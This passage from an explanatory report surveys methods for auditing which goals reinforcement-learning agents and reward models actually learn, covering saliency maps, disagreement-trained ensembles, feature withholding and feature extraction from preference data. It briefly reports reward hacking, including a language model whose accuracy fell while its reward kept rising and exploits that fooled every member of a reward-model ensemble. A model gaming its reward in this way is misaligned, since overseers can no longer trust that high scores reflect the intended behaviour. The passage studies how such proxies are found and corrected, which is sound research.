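In the top row, the maps match the ideal map moderately well, so someone who already suspected the tag could confirm that the maps highlight it. But the clean networks' maps also highlight the tag, and for dog breeds they match the ideal map better than the maps from the network that relies on the tag, so an auditor could easily flag a clean network by mistake.

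The bottom row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps do not reveal the problem to such an auditor. The low values mean that the two networks' maps looked different, but any two separately trained networks may produce different maps, and an auditor usually has no clean network for comparison. With the blurred background, maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

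They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw gradient-based maps without a warning about artifacts gave the clean network a median of 4 and the network that relied on an artifact a median of 3. The maps may have made these people hesitate, but they did not clearly reject the faulty network. Its median was also 3 among people who saw the maps with a warning. The only group that rejected it had a warning and a different tool, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user names.

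### A reply to the planted-artifact study

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a second classifier. They planted one of three artifacts (a small square, a stripe or random noise) in images of simple shapes. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the second classifier on labeled maps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could tell which kind of network produced the maps from the other 60. Guessing would be right half the time.

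The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes, depending on the artifact, and at least 98% of the time on images of three-dimensional scenes. It did nearly as well on three-dimensional scenes that neither contained the artifact nor belonged to its class, although people could see nothing suspicious in the saliency maps for those scenes.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticize the similarity measure in the earlier study. When they applied it to artificial maps of pure noise, the noise scored 0.965 out of 1 for similarity to the ideal map. This is a serious flaw if it affects the original results, but it may not. Adebayo and colleagues report that two random images typically score far below 0.1, so the measure seems to have behaved differently in the two studies.

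The main findings are compatible because the two papers tested different things. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps help a person who doesn't know what is wrong, while Cardozo and colleagues found that maps do contain information about what is wrong. But the second classifier learned from 140 networks labeled by whether they relied on that specific artifact. An auditor with one agent and no labels couldn't train such a classifier. The auditor could train labeled agents by making the generator vary a suspected feature, but would have to name the feature first. It would then be simpler to test the original agent on levels where the feature doesn't coincide with the goal.

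### Tracking attention through training

An auditor can measure how much of the total relevance falls on each object instead of judging individual maps by eye. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) did this throughout training. They labeled the objects in 50 game frames, added up the relevance within each object and averaged over the frames. Because they used the same frames at every stage, any change in the result came from the agent.

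In Breakout, about 60% of the relevance ended up on the bricks for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two related algorithms, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When Beylier and colleagues changed the color of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while the A2C and PPO agents did about as well as before. Changing the color of the wall and the score display, which had little relevance for any of the agents, had no measurable effect.

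They also built a version of Pong with a second ball that never affected the reward. Agents trained on it focused mainly on the useful ball, but the second ball kept some relevance. In trials where an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one with more relevance but sometimes went for the useless one. Swapping the balls' colors did not change these preferences. An auditor who saw that relevance could have added "return the second ball" to the list before running the trials.

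In a third task, a simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the color on a display. When the buttons stayed in place, an agent could learn their positions from its joint readings and ignore how they looked. This resembles the fixed coin in CoinRun. Agents trained with moving buttons relied significantly more on seeing the buttons, but they also performed much worse, so the comparison is weaker than the one in Breakout. Moving the buttons for agents trained on fixed ones would be a more direct check.

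These results are more encouraging than those of Atrey and colleagues, probably because Beylier and colleagues compared agents under controlled conditions and checked their main interpretations with behavioral tests. They also got broadly similar patterns from other types of map. But someone has to list the objects in advance, and relations such as distance and speed are hard to label. In Pong, the feature that mattered was one of these relations, the distance between the paddles. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal vectors as a few active features, can produce candidate features that nobody listed. A later section describes this for text data.

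### Policies that people can read

Researchers discovered the Pong shortcut because the agent's policy was a decision tree. People usually make such trees by training a neural network and then fitting a tree that imitates it, as Delfosse and colleagues did. If the tree imitates the network poorly, they learn little about the network from reading the tree.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning, so the policy people read is the one that earned the reward. In Marton's tests, trees fitted to a network performed about 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations worse than the network on average. The directly trained trees lost essentially no performance because there was no conversion step.

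Marton tried the method on a grid world called DistShift, where the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal that is always in the top right corner. The tree solved the task, but none of its rules involved looking for the goal. The agent kept an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and it avoided stepping into lava. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural-network agents failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted that failure by reading the networks. After he retrained the tree on levels with random positions, it learned to go to the goal.

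The generator's rules for DistShift would have suggested the candidate "go to the top right corner". The tree instead showed "follow the wall", which also explains why the agent got stuck rather than going to the corner.

Readable trees work best when the input is already a short list of meaningful quantities. Delfosse and colleagues took the positions of objects from the game's memory instead of the screen. Marton's trees were small, averaging about 50 nodes in his control tasks, and matched neural networks in several tasks. In a spacecraft-landing task, however, the tree scored −57 and the network 241. An auditor could train a tree to find candidate features with little effort, even if the agent under audit is a network. The network may have learned to use other features, so each candidate would still need a test on the network itself, like the one with the invisible opponent.

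### Using a map in an audit

A saliency map is most useful for adding candidate goals to the list. Suppose a map for the mouse that finds cheese on a dish assigns 40% of the relevance to the dish and 10% to the cheese. That is a good reason to add "go to the dish", but it doesn't prove that this is the mouse's goal, because the mouse may use the dish only as a landmark for finding the cheese. The auditor should write down what each explanation predicts when the dish and cheese are far apart and both in plain view. The mouse should turn toward the cheese if it uses the dish as a landmark, but not if its goal is the dish.

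The auditor shouldn't rule out a candidate feature just because it is dark on the saliency map. The feature may share its pixels with the intended goal, have a backup signal elsewhere in the image, or have no pixels of its own, as with direction of travel. The auditor also shouldn't rank candidates by brightness alone, because in Amidar the same brightness was associated with very different losses of reward.

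## How can disagreement between models expose rival goals?

An auditor can look for rival goals by comparing the predictions of several models. Suppose two models learn to predict reward from frames of CoinRun, and one tracks the coin while the other tracks the end wall. They make the same predictions on every training level, where the coin is always at the end wall, but different ones when the coin is moved. Levels on which models disagree are therefore places where two candidate goals may predict different rewards, and the auditor can find them without naming either goal in advance. However, models trained in the usual way often agree because they have all learned the same proxy.

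### What changes with the random seed

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe the models that training might return as a set:

F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε },

where F contains every model the network can represent, L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training distribution, and ε is small. All members of this set make nearly the same predictions on data like the training data, but they may differ widely on other data. Which member training returns depends partly on the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of its experience.

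Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to reach a yellow line. In each test, 100 agents that differed only in their random seed played the same 1,000 levels. The agents split when they had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, but when the line was red, most of them strongly preferred the gem. An auditor who ran only the red-line test might have concluded that all 100 had learned the same thing.

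Some differences are too rare for a small ensemble to reveal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and offered them 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If one training run in 512 produces such an agent, an ensemble of five has about a 1% chance of including one, and an auditor would need about 1,500 agents for a 95% chance.

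### Why an ordinary ensemble may agree on the proxy

The random seed matters less when one feature is much easier to learn than the others. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) reports training 100 image classifiers on drawings in which color, orientation, scale and shape each predicted the label perfectly. All 100 relied on color. On photographs of faces where ethnicity, gender and age were equally predictive, all 100 relied on ethnicity. A larger ensemble trained the same way would probably also have agreed completely.

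In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested ensembles in a simplified CoinRun where lava was the only obstacle. They trained five agents separately on the same 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, then combined their choices by majority vote or averaging. On new levels, the ensembles fell into the lava about as often as a single agent and solved about as many levels, though they did slightly better with only 10 training levels.

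Disagreement between the five agents still helped predict falls. Each agent estimates how much reward it can expect from its current position. Kenton and colleagues combined the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the five estimates into a score for predicting falls, U = αμ + βσ. With 10 training levels, including σ improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less with more training levels or when predicting 10 steps ahead. The experiment tested whether disagreement predicts incompetence. It could not test whether disagreement exposes a rival goal, because the coin was always on the right and all five agents could have been heading for the right-hand end instead of the coin.

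A little algebra shows why agreement is weak evidence. Write the error of model i on some input as c + eᵢ, where c is an error that all the models share and eᵢ is its own. The difference between two models is then

(c + eᵢ) − (c + eⱼ) = eᵢ − eⱼ,

so the shared error cancels out. Averaging more models shrinks the individual errors but leaves c unchanged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of AI judges, whose disagreement gives no information about an error common to all of them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training against n unbiased reward models approaches the ideal result at a rate of 1/√n, but this doesn't help with mistakes that the models share.

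Shared errors occur in practice. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained ensembles of reward models, which are networks that predict how much people will like a language model's output. The ensembles were harder to exploit than single reward models, but some exploits worked on every member. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in the seed for the final stage of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained against several evaluators at first solved more math problems, but with longer training its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. An auditor who relies on an ordinary ensemble should therefore vary the network's architecture and pretraining as well as the final seed.

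### Training models to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, makes disagreement part of the training objective. It uses one network with N heads, small final layers that each make a prediction from the same internal features. Training requires labeled data in which the rival features coincide and unlabeled data in which they sometimes do not. For an agent, the labels could record whether a frame carried a reward.

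The training loss has three parts. The first is the usual cross-entropy, which makes every head fit the n labeled examples:

L_fit(fᵢ) = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ(y | x),

where pᵢ(y | x) is the probability that head i gives to the correct label y of example x.

The second part penalizes shared information between heads. Let ŷᵢ be the prediction of head i on an unlabeled example. For each pair of heads, the penalty is the mutual information between their predictions, the same measure that an auditor can apply to features and reward:

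L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ).

Lee and colleagues penalized the information shared between heads rather than simply rewarding opposite predictions. A head that always contradicts another relies on the same feature, and the two share as much information as two identical heads, so the penalty is just as high.

The third part is a regularizer. A head could share no information with the others by giving every unlabeled example the same label. To prevent this, DivDis compares how often each head predicts each label with an expected distribution p(y), often the one in the labeled data:

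L_reg(fᵢ) = Σ p(ŷᵢ = y) log [ p(ŷᵢ = y) / p(y) ].

The whole objective is

Σᵢ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two added terms.

To choose a head after training, DivDis ranks the unlabeled examples by the total difference between the heads' predictions, Σ_{i≠j} |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|. A person labels the top few, and DivDis selects the head that gets the most right. Labeling a random sample also works but takes more labels, since the heads will agree on many of the examples.

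Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the labeled photographs, the background always matched the bird. They scored each method by its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, while an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using extra labels to pick the better network in the ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%, because neither network had learned to ignore the background.

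### A two-feature example

Suppose a model learns to predict reward from CoinRun frames using two features, whether the character is touching the coin and whether the character is at the right-hand end of the level. In the labeled frames, both are true or both are false. Suppose the auditor then collects 100 unlabeled frames from levels with the coin in random places, and each of the four combinations occurs 25 times.

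Any rule that uses only these features and fits the labeled frames must predict reward when both are true and no reward when neither is. It can predict either outcome in each of the two mixed cases, which leaves four rules: "coin", "end", "both" and "either". All four fit the labeled frames perfectly, so the table gives only the other two terms of the loss, in bits, with both weights set to 1 and each pair of heads counted once.

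| Rules learned by the two heads | Shared information | Regularizer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "End" and "end" | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Coin" and "both" | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| "Both" and "either" | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| "Coin" and "end" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary ensemble could easily end up in the top row, since nothing in its training penalizes that outcome. DivDis favors the bottom row, but without its regularizer, "both" and "either" would have almost as low a loss as "coin" and "end".

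The "coin" and "end" heads disagree on 50 of the 100 frames. The auditor picks one in which the character touches a coin in the middle of the level and asks whether that frame deserves a reward. The answer is yes, so the "coin" head matches the intended goal. The auditor also gets a candidate proxy from the "end" head, "go to the right-hand end".

### Two reward hypotheses in CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with an agent that plays the game *CoinRun*, using their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). They trained the agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right and without reward information, while the program saved the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these frames with the labeled ones and produced two hypotheses about the reward, which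 corresponded to "go right" and "get the coin".

Armstrong and colleagues built two agents from these hypotheses. The first, a "prudent" agent, maximized the average of the two hypotheses. The second used only one, which a person could choose by looking at one high-scoring image for each hypothesis. That choice takes a single bit of feedback. The second agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on levels with random coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. The researchers tested both agents on 50,000 new levels and compared them with a baseline that moved or jumped right at random.

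| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 55.50% | n/a |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Average of both hypotheses | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| Chosen hypothesis | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The standard agent barely beat the baseline, and its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. The agent with the chosen hypothesis did much better, though it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Part of its gain could come from the extra practice on levels with random coins. But in one level it turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall. This is good evidence that the two agents had different goals, because practice at jumping would not make an agent turn back.

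ACE's developers, at the company Aligned AI, ran this test themselves. They called the algorithm proprietary and did not explain how it produced the two hypotheses, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment from the paper. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, a 2025 paper by Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, gives a training loss for ACE, with a patent pending. It covers image and text classifiers, not game-playing agents.

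### How often the features must come apart

In the two-feature example, the coin and end rules gave different predictions on half of the unlabeled frames, which is ideal for DivDis. If they differed on only 5%, the "coin" and "end" heads would share 0.71 bits of information instead of none. Two heads that disagreed on half the frames because of something irrelevant, such as the background, could have a lower loss. Training would then push the heads away from the rules that the auditor wants to find.

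Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested this on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck. The digit and vehicle always matched in the labeled data. DivDis worked best when they matched in half of the unlabeled images. D-BAT, the method from *Agree to Disagree*, trains models to disagree as much as possible on the unlabeled data, and worked best when the digit and vehicle never matched there. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other match rates. Both methods do no better than guessing when the features match in every unlabeled image. New levels from the original CoinRun generator would therefore be useless as comparison data.

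Daniels and colleagues designed ACE to need only a minimum for how often the features come apart. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabeled examples and the auditor assumes that the features differ in at least 10% of them, half in each direction. The program finds the k = 50 examples on which head 1 most nearly predicts 0 and head 2 most nearly predicts 1, and calls this set T₀₁. It finds 50 for the opposite case, T₁₀. It then trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those 100 examples only:

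L_unlabeled = (1/k) Σ_{x∈T₀₁} [ℓ₁(0, x) + ℓ₂(1, x)] + (1/k) Σ_{x∈T₁₀} [ℓ₁(1, x) + ℓ₂(0, x)].

Here ℓᵢ(y, x) is the loss of head i if y were the correct label for x. The program chooses the sets again during training, so small initial differences between the heads can grow into distinct rules. The other 900 examples don't affect this part of the loss, so it doesn't push the heads to disagree about ordinary cases.

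ACE uses an assumed minimum for how often the features predict different labels. Across six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% did better than DivDis and D-BAT when the true rate was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it did best when the true rate was 50% or more, and badly when it was lower. An auditor rarely knows the true rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several minimums and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. They admit their cutoff for "noticeably" was somewhat ad hoc, and they chose it with access to the right answers.

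### Heads that differ in meaningless ways

Even with suitable comparison data, the heads may not learn anything a person would recognize. Daniels and colleagues warn that heads may all fit the labeled data but disagree because of unrelated features. In CoinRun, one head might use the end wall and another an odd mixture of the end wall and the color of the sky.

Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone does not guarantee that any model's predictions are accurate. For m unlabeled examples with two possible labels, they show that there can be 2m − 1 sets of predictions, no two of which agree on more than half the examples and none of which is right on more than half. For instance, if there are two examples and both correct labels are 1, the predictions (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) meet the diversity requirement, but none is better than guessing. The methods work in practice because networks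 tend to learn some rules before others, and the rules they learn early sometimes include the intended one.

The choice of network is therefore crucial. In one of their experiments with D-BAT, a simple fully connected network got 89% of test images right and a convolutional network got 57%. With the same labeled data but different unlabeled data, the fully connected network got 55% and the convolutional network 77%. Adding hypotheses did not make up for a poor choice of network. On the bird photographs, going from two hypotheses to five left D-BAT's best accuracy at 57.1% and DivDis's at around 50%.

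An auditor should look at a sample of examples where two heads disagree and try to describe what separates them. As with error clusters, the description is only a hypothesis until the auditor checks it on new levels.

### Generating the comparison data

Sometimes nobody has data in which the features vary independently. Scimeca and colleagues tried to generate such data with diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise step by step. They trained these models on fully correlated images, but the models still produced some new combinations, such as shapes in colors those shapes had never had in training. The researchers then trained 100 classifiers to fit the same original images and disagree on 3,000 generated ones.

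Early in training, the diffusion model produces many new combinations but poor images. Later, the images improve and it still produces some new combinations. With too much training, it reproduces the original data almost perfectly, including the correlation. For the drawings, Scimeca and colleagues could count new combinations with a nearly perfect classifier trained on every combination. An auditor with the data to train such a classifier wouldn't need generated images, so an auditor who does need them would have to decide when to stop training in some other way.

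The generated images led some classifiers to stop relying mainly on the easiest feature. Depending on the disagreement loss, this happened in 4% to 11% of the classifiers for the drawings, where the easiest feature was color, and 2% to 23% for the faces, where it was ethnicity. With real images in which the features were uncorrelated, the ranges were 1% to 16% for the drawings and 6% to 38% for the faces. These shares are small, but an auditor needs only one model that relies on a different feature to get a new candidate.

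The models also have to keep fitting the training data, and many did so less well. Average accuracy on drawings like those in training fell from 100% to between 76% and 92%. Accuracy fell further in an earlier version of the study, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023). One disagreement loss moved 46% of the face classifiers away from relying on ethnicity, but average accuracy fell from 93% to 59%, where guessing would give 50%. A model that no longer predicts the training labels isn't evidence of which rules fit the training data, so the auditor should discard it before comparing the rest.

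Generated images are also less useful for agents than for classifiers. An auditor can check what reward a model predicts for an image of a coin in midair, but the agent can't continue playing from that image. If auditors can change the environment generator to vary many features independently, it will supply better comparison data.

### Withholding features

Another way to get models that rely on different features is to hide some features from each one. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, did this for agents whose input is a short list of quantities. They trained one network that also received a list of ones and zeros marking which features were visible. In each training episode, they kept a subset of the features and blanked out the rest, so the network learned a separate policy for every subset.

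ReCCoVER then looks for important states, defined as those the original agent values more highly than any state it could reach in one step. In each one, it sets a single feature to a new value, which breaks that feature's correlation with the others. It then lets the original agent and the policies for each subset of features play on for a few steps. If the original agent does badly and one of the others does much better, ReCCoVER flags the state. If they all do badly, the change may have made the task impossible. This comparison is an advantage over tests that only record a drop in score.

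In one test, a taxi had to take a passenger to one of four destinations, and a description of the passenger usually predicted the right one. Gajcin and Dusparic deliberately trained an agent to rely on the description by scrambling the destination during training. ReCCoVER examined 16 important states and flagged 4 of them, one for each destination, where the taxi was about to drop the passenger off. It flagged none of the states where the taxi was picking the passenger up, since the destination doesn't matter there.

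In the other test, an agent had learned to copy the car in front and ignore the traffic light. ReCCoVER flagged the case in which the light was red but the other car drove on. A policy given the light but not the other car's action as input stopped correctly. It could not have handled the whole task, though, because the agent also needs the other car's action to avoid a collision. The right feature to ignore can therefore change from one moment to the next.

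In these tests, ReCCoVER found confounds that the researchers had planted, which doesn't show that it would find an unknown one. Gajcin and Dusparic also chose the feature subsets by hand, using 4 of the 32 possible subsets of the taxi task's five features and 3 of the 64 for the traffic task's six. The number of possible subsets doubles with each additional feature. Someone must also name the features first, so the method is better suited to comparing possible confounds from earlier audits than to finding new ones in images.

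### Checking the agent against the rival models

Heads trained with DivDis or ACE show which goals fit the training data, but the agent under audit may have learned any of them or none. The auditor should run the agent on levels where the heads disagree. If the agent runs past the coin to where only the "end" head predicts reward, "go to the right-hand end" becomes a more likely goal. If its behavior fits neither head, the auditor needs another hypothesis, such as a mixed goal like that of the maze agent that sought the cheese only when it was close.

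Agreement between the heads doesn't show that there is no rival goal. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on images made of four pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in the labeled data. The unlabeled data broke all the correlations, and they used four heads, as many as there were pictures. The best head for the handwritten digits was right 99% of the time, but the best head for the photographs of objects was right 53%, barely better than guessing. If the intended goal had been to classify the photographs, all four heads would have missed it.

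## How are reward-tracking features found in language-model training data?

The same kind of audit applies to language models, though they usually train on text rather than generated levels. Each prompt corresponds to a level, and the model's response corresponds to the agent's path through it. Much of the reward comes from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label showing which one a person preferred. When the model works as an agent, for instance by playing a game through written commands, the auditor also has transcripts of its reasoning, messages and actions.

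Text is harder to audit than a maze. People and other language models wrote the data, so there are usually no placement rules to read. A maze also has a short list of properties to log, such as coordinates and colors, while text can vary in many more ways, including how polite, vague, technical or on topic it is. Most of the methods below therefore use a second model to propose features.

### When a feature is itself rewarded

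Developers often use preference pairs to train a reward model, then train the language model to get high scores from it. If a feature merely accompanies good answers in the pairs, the reward model can learn to reward the feature itself.

If accurate answers in the data tend to contain bullet points, then bullet points are confounded with accuracy, and the reward model may learn to score them highly. The language model would then have a misspecified reward, because it could get a higher score by adding bullet points to a wrong answer.

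If the reward model scores accuracy and ignores bullet points, the bullet points only correlate with the reward. The language model might still learn to pursue them, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. The auditor can check whether the reward model rewards bullet points directly by adding them to a response, changing nothing else and scoring it again. The next section describes experiments in which researchers planted correlated cues in the training of tool-using agents.

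### Extracting features from preference pairs

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, search preference data without a prepared list of features. They write the probability of an example as

Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = Pr(p) · Pr(r_A, r_B | p) · Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p),

where p is the prompt, r_A and r_B are the responses, and y is 1 if the person preferred r_A and 0 otherwise. The factor Pr(r_A, r_B | p) determines what the data can measure. If paired responses never differ in some feature, the labels contain no information about whether people like it.

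How developers produce the responses therefore matters even before anyone labels them. In two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, people received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from a single model told to write four answers with diverse values, and differed mainly in content.

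To find such differences automatically, Movva and colleagues turn each response into an embedding and subtract one from the other:

e_Δ = e_A − e_B.

The vector e_Δ captures how the responses differ, but its individual numbers can't be interpreted on their own. A sparse autoencoder produces numbers that are easier to interpret. Its encoder converts e_Δ into a list z of M numbers, and its decoder approximately reconstructs e_Δ from z. Training reduces the reconstruction error while allowing only about K of the numbers to be nonzero for each pair. Because only a few numbers describe each difference, each one tends to represent something recognizable, such as the use of emojis. M = 32 and K = 4 worked well for every dataset. Larger values produced more redundant features and hardly improved predictions.

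A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. To check this, another language model reads 300 other pairs and judges which response in each pair better fits the description. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values after correction for multiple testing.

The last step relates each feature to people's choices with a logistic regression:

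Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γ ℓ_Δ),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), z_j is the value of feature j, and ℓ_Δ is the difference in word count. Including length matters because people often prefer longer responses, so anything common in long responses would otherwise look popular. The coefficient β_j is then converted into a change in win rate, the average difference in the predicted chance of winning when the feature points toward a response instead of away from it.

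Fitting one feature at a time avoids the sign changes that made the maze agent's regression confusing, but two overlapping features can then both appear to explain the same preference.

Together, the features predicted choices fairly well, averaging 0.672 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A trained reward model averaged 0.766. Some people in Community Alignment also explained their choices in writing. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

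### What people's choices reward in practice

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and concentrated on five: LMArena, where visitors compare chatbots; HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants; PRISM; Community Alignment; and posts from Reddit. The other two were PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. These are some of the features they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) | How often it occurs |
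|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |

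The sustainability result is a good example of a confounded feature. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts, so people seem to have rejected the answers for being off topic. Dislike of environmentalism seems less likely to be the reason, since 75% of the people in Community Alignment place themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model trained on these pairs might learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it. Prompts about sustainability would be a natural decorrelation test.

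In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strong, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often contained unsafe content. People overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. If the developers want a safe assistant, these labels reward the wrong behavior. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its other scores stayed within the margin of error.

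The same feature can also have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, and the two effects could then cancel out, as they did in the brick and hedge mazes, so it is safer to audit each dataset separately first.

The method is least useful when the intended goal is a correct answer. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. An auditor would need separate correctness labels to test whether correctness still adds information about reward once a feature is known.

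### From training data to a biased reward model

Correlations in preference data matter only if a model learns from them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied both the data and the models for five features chosen in advance: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery of the user.

All four of the reward models tested had been trained on the Skywork collection. In 2,500 examples from that collection, when only one of the two responses used lists, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

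Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested the reward models on altered responses. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, instead of with the original, to keep the side effects of rewriting from distorting the result. For each feature, they made 100 pairs and collected three human judgments on each pair. They measured how often a reward model scored the version with more of the feature higher, which they call skew, and how often its ranking differed from the human majority's, which they call miscalibration.

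Across all five features, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The size of a feature's imbalance in the training data predicted these differences poorly. Jargon had a much smaller imbalance than lists, but the models' preferences about jargon differed from people's more than 50% of the time. For lists, the rate was only about 15%, because people liked lists too. An auditor who ranked features by their correlation with the labels would have tested lists before jargon, even though jargon was the more serious problem.

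To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had the feature, added it to the rejected response and trained on the result. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. Every new pair had the feature only in the rejected response, so the feature was correlated with rejection in the new data, the reverse of the original pattern.

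The experiment shows that changing the data changes the bias. It doesn't prove that the original imbalance caused the bias, because the researchers did not retrain the models on Skywork data with the imbalance removed. The models may also have acquired some preferences during pretraining.

### Patterns written as code

Bharadwaj and colleagues had to name their five features in advance. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the process for text classifiers, from proposing features to testing whether a model uses them.

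In the discovery stage, a language model reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for more than 300 words. The code can then check the whole dataset for the pattern without relying on a language model's judgment.

The validation stage measures how strongly each pattern b goes with a label y, using the odds ratio:

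OR = [P(y | b) / (1 − P(y | b))] / [P(y | not b) / (1 − P(y | not b))].

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Ravuru and Srivastava keep patterns with a ratio of at least 1.5 that are statistically significant after correcting for multiple testing, then require the same result on the 30% of the data set aside. They tried this on a dataset where a classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The language model proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 were valid and distinct, and the final selection contained 10.

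Causal verification then tests a particular classifier. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the auditor measures

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text).

For example, "contradiction" examples often contain words like "never". If removing those words makes the classifier less confident of a contradiction, even though the sentences still contradict each other, it relied on the words. The classifier BERT relied on 9 of the 10 patterns, and RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on only 6. The test did not show that either classifier relied on the pattern with the highest odds ratio, about 10, but only 27 examples were usable for that pattern, so the test could have missed a real effect. In two datasets of film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 testable patterns with strong correlations.

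Edits often removed several patterns at once, so Δp can overstate the effect of any one of them. The method also can't find features that are hard to express in code, such as topic or writing style. A sparse autoencoder is better suited to those, while code is better for exact counts and lengths.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran discovery and validation, but not causal verification, on the six parts of RewardBench 2:

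| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected responses | 6.4 |
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Chosen responses | 25.5 |
| Math | An offer to help solve the problem "step by step" | Chosen responses | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen responses | 2.8 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | Chosen responses | 3.6 |
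| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates | n/a | n/a |

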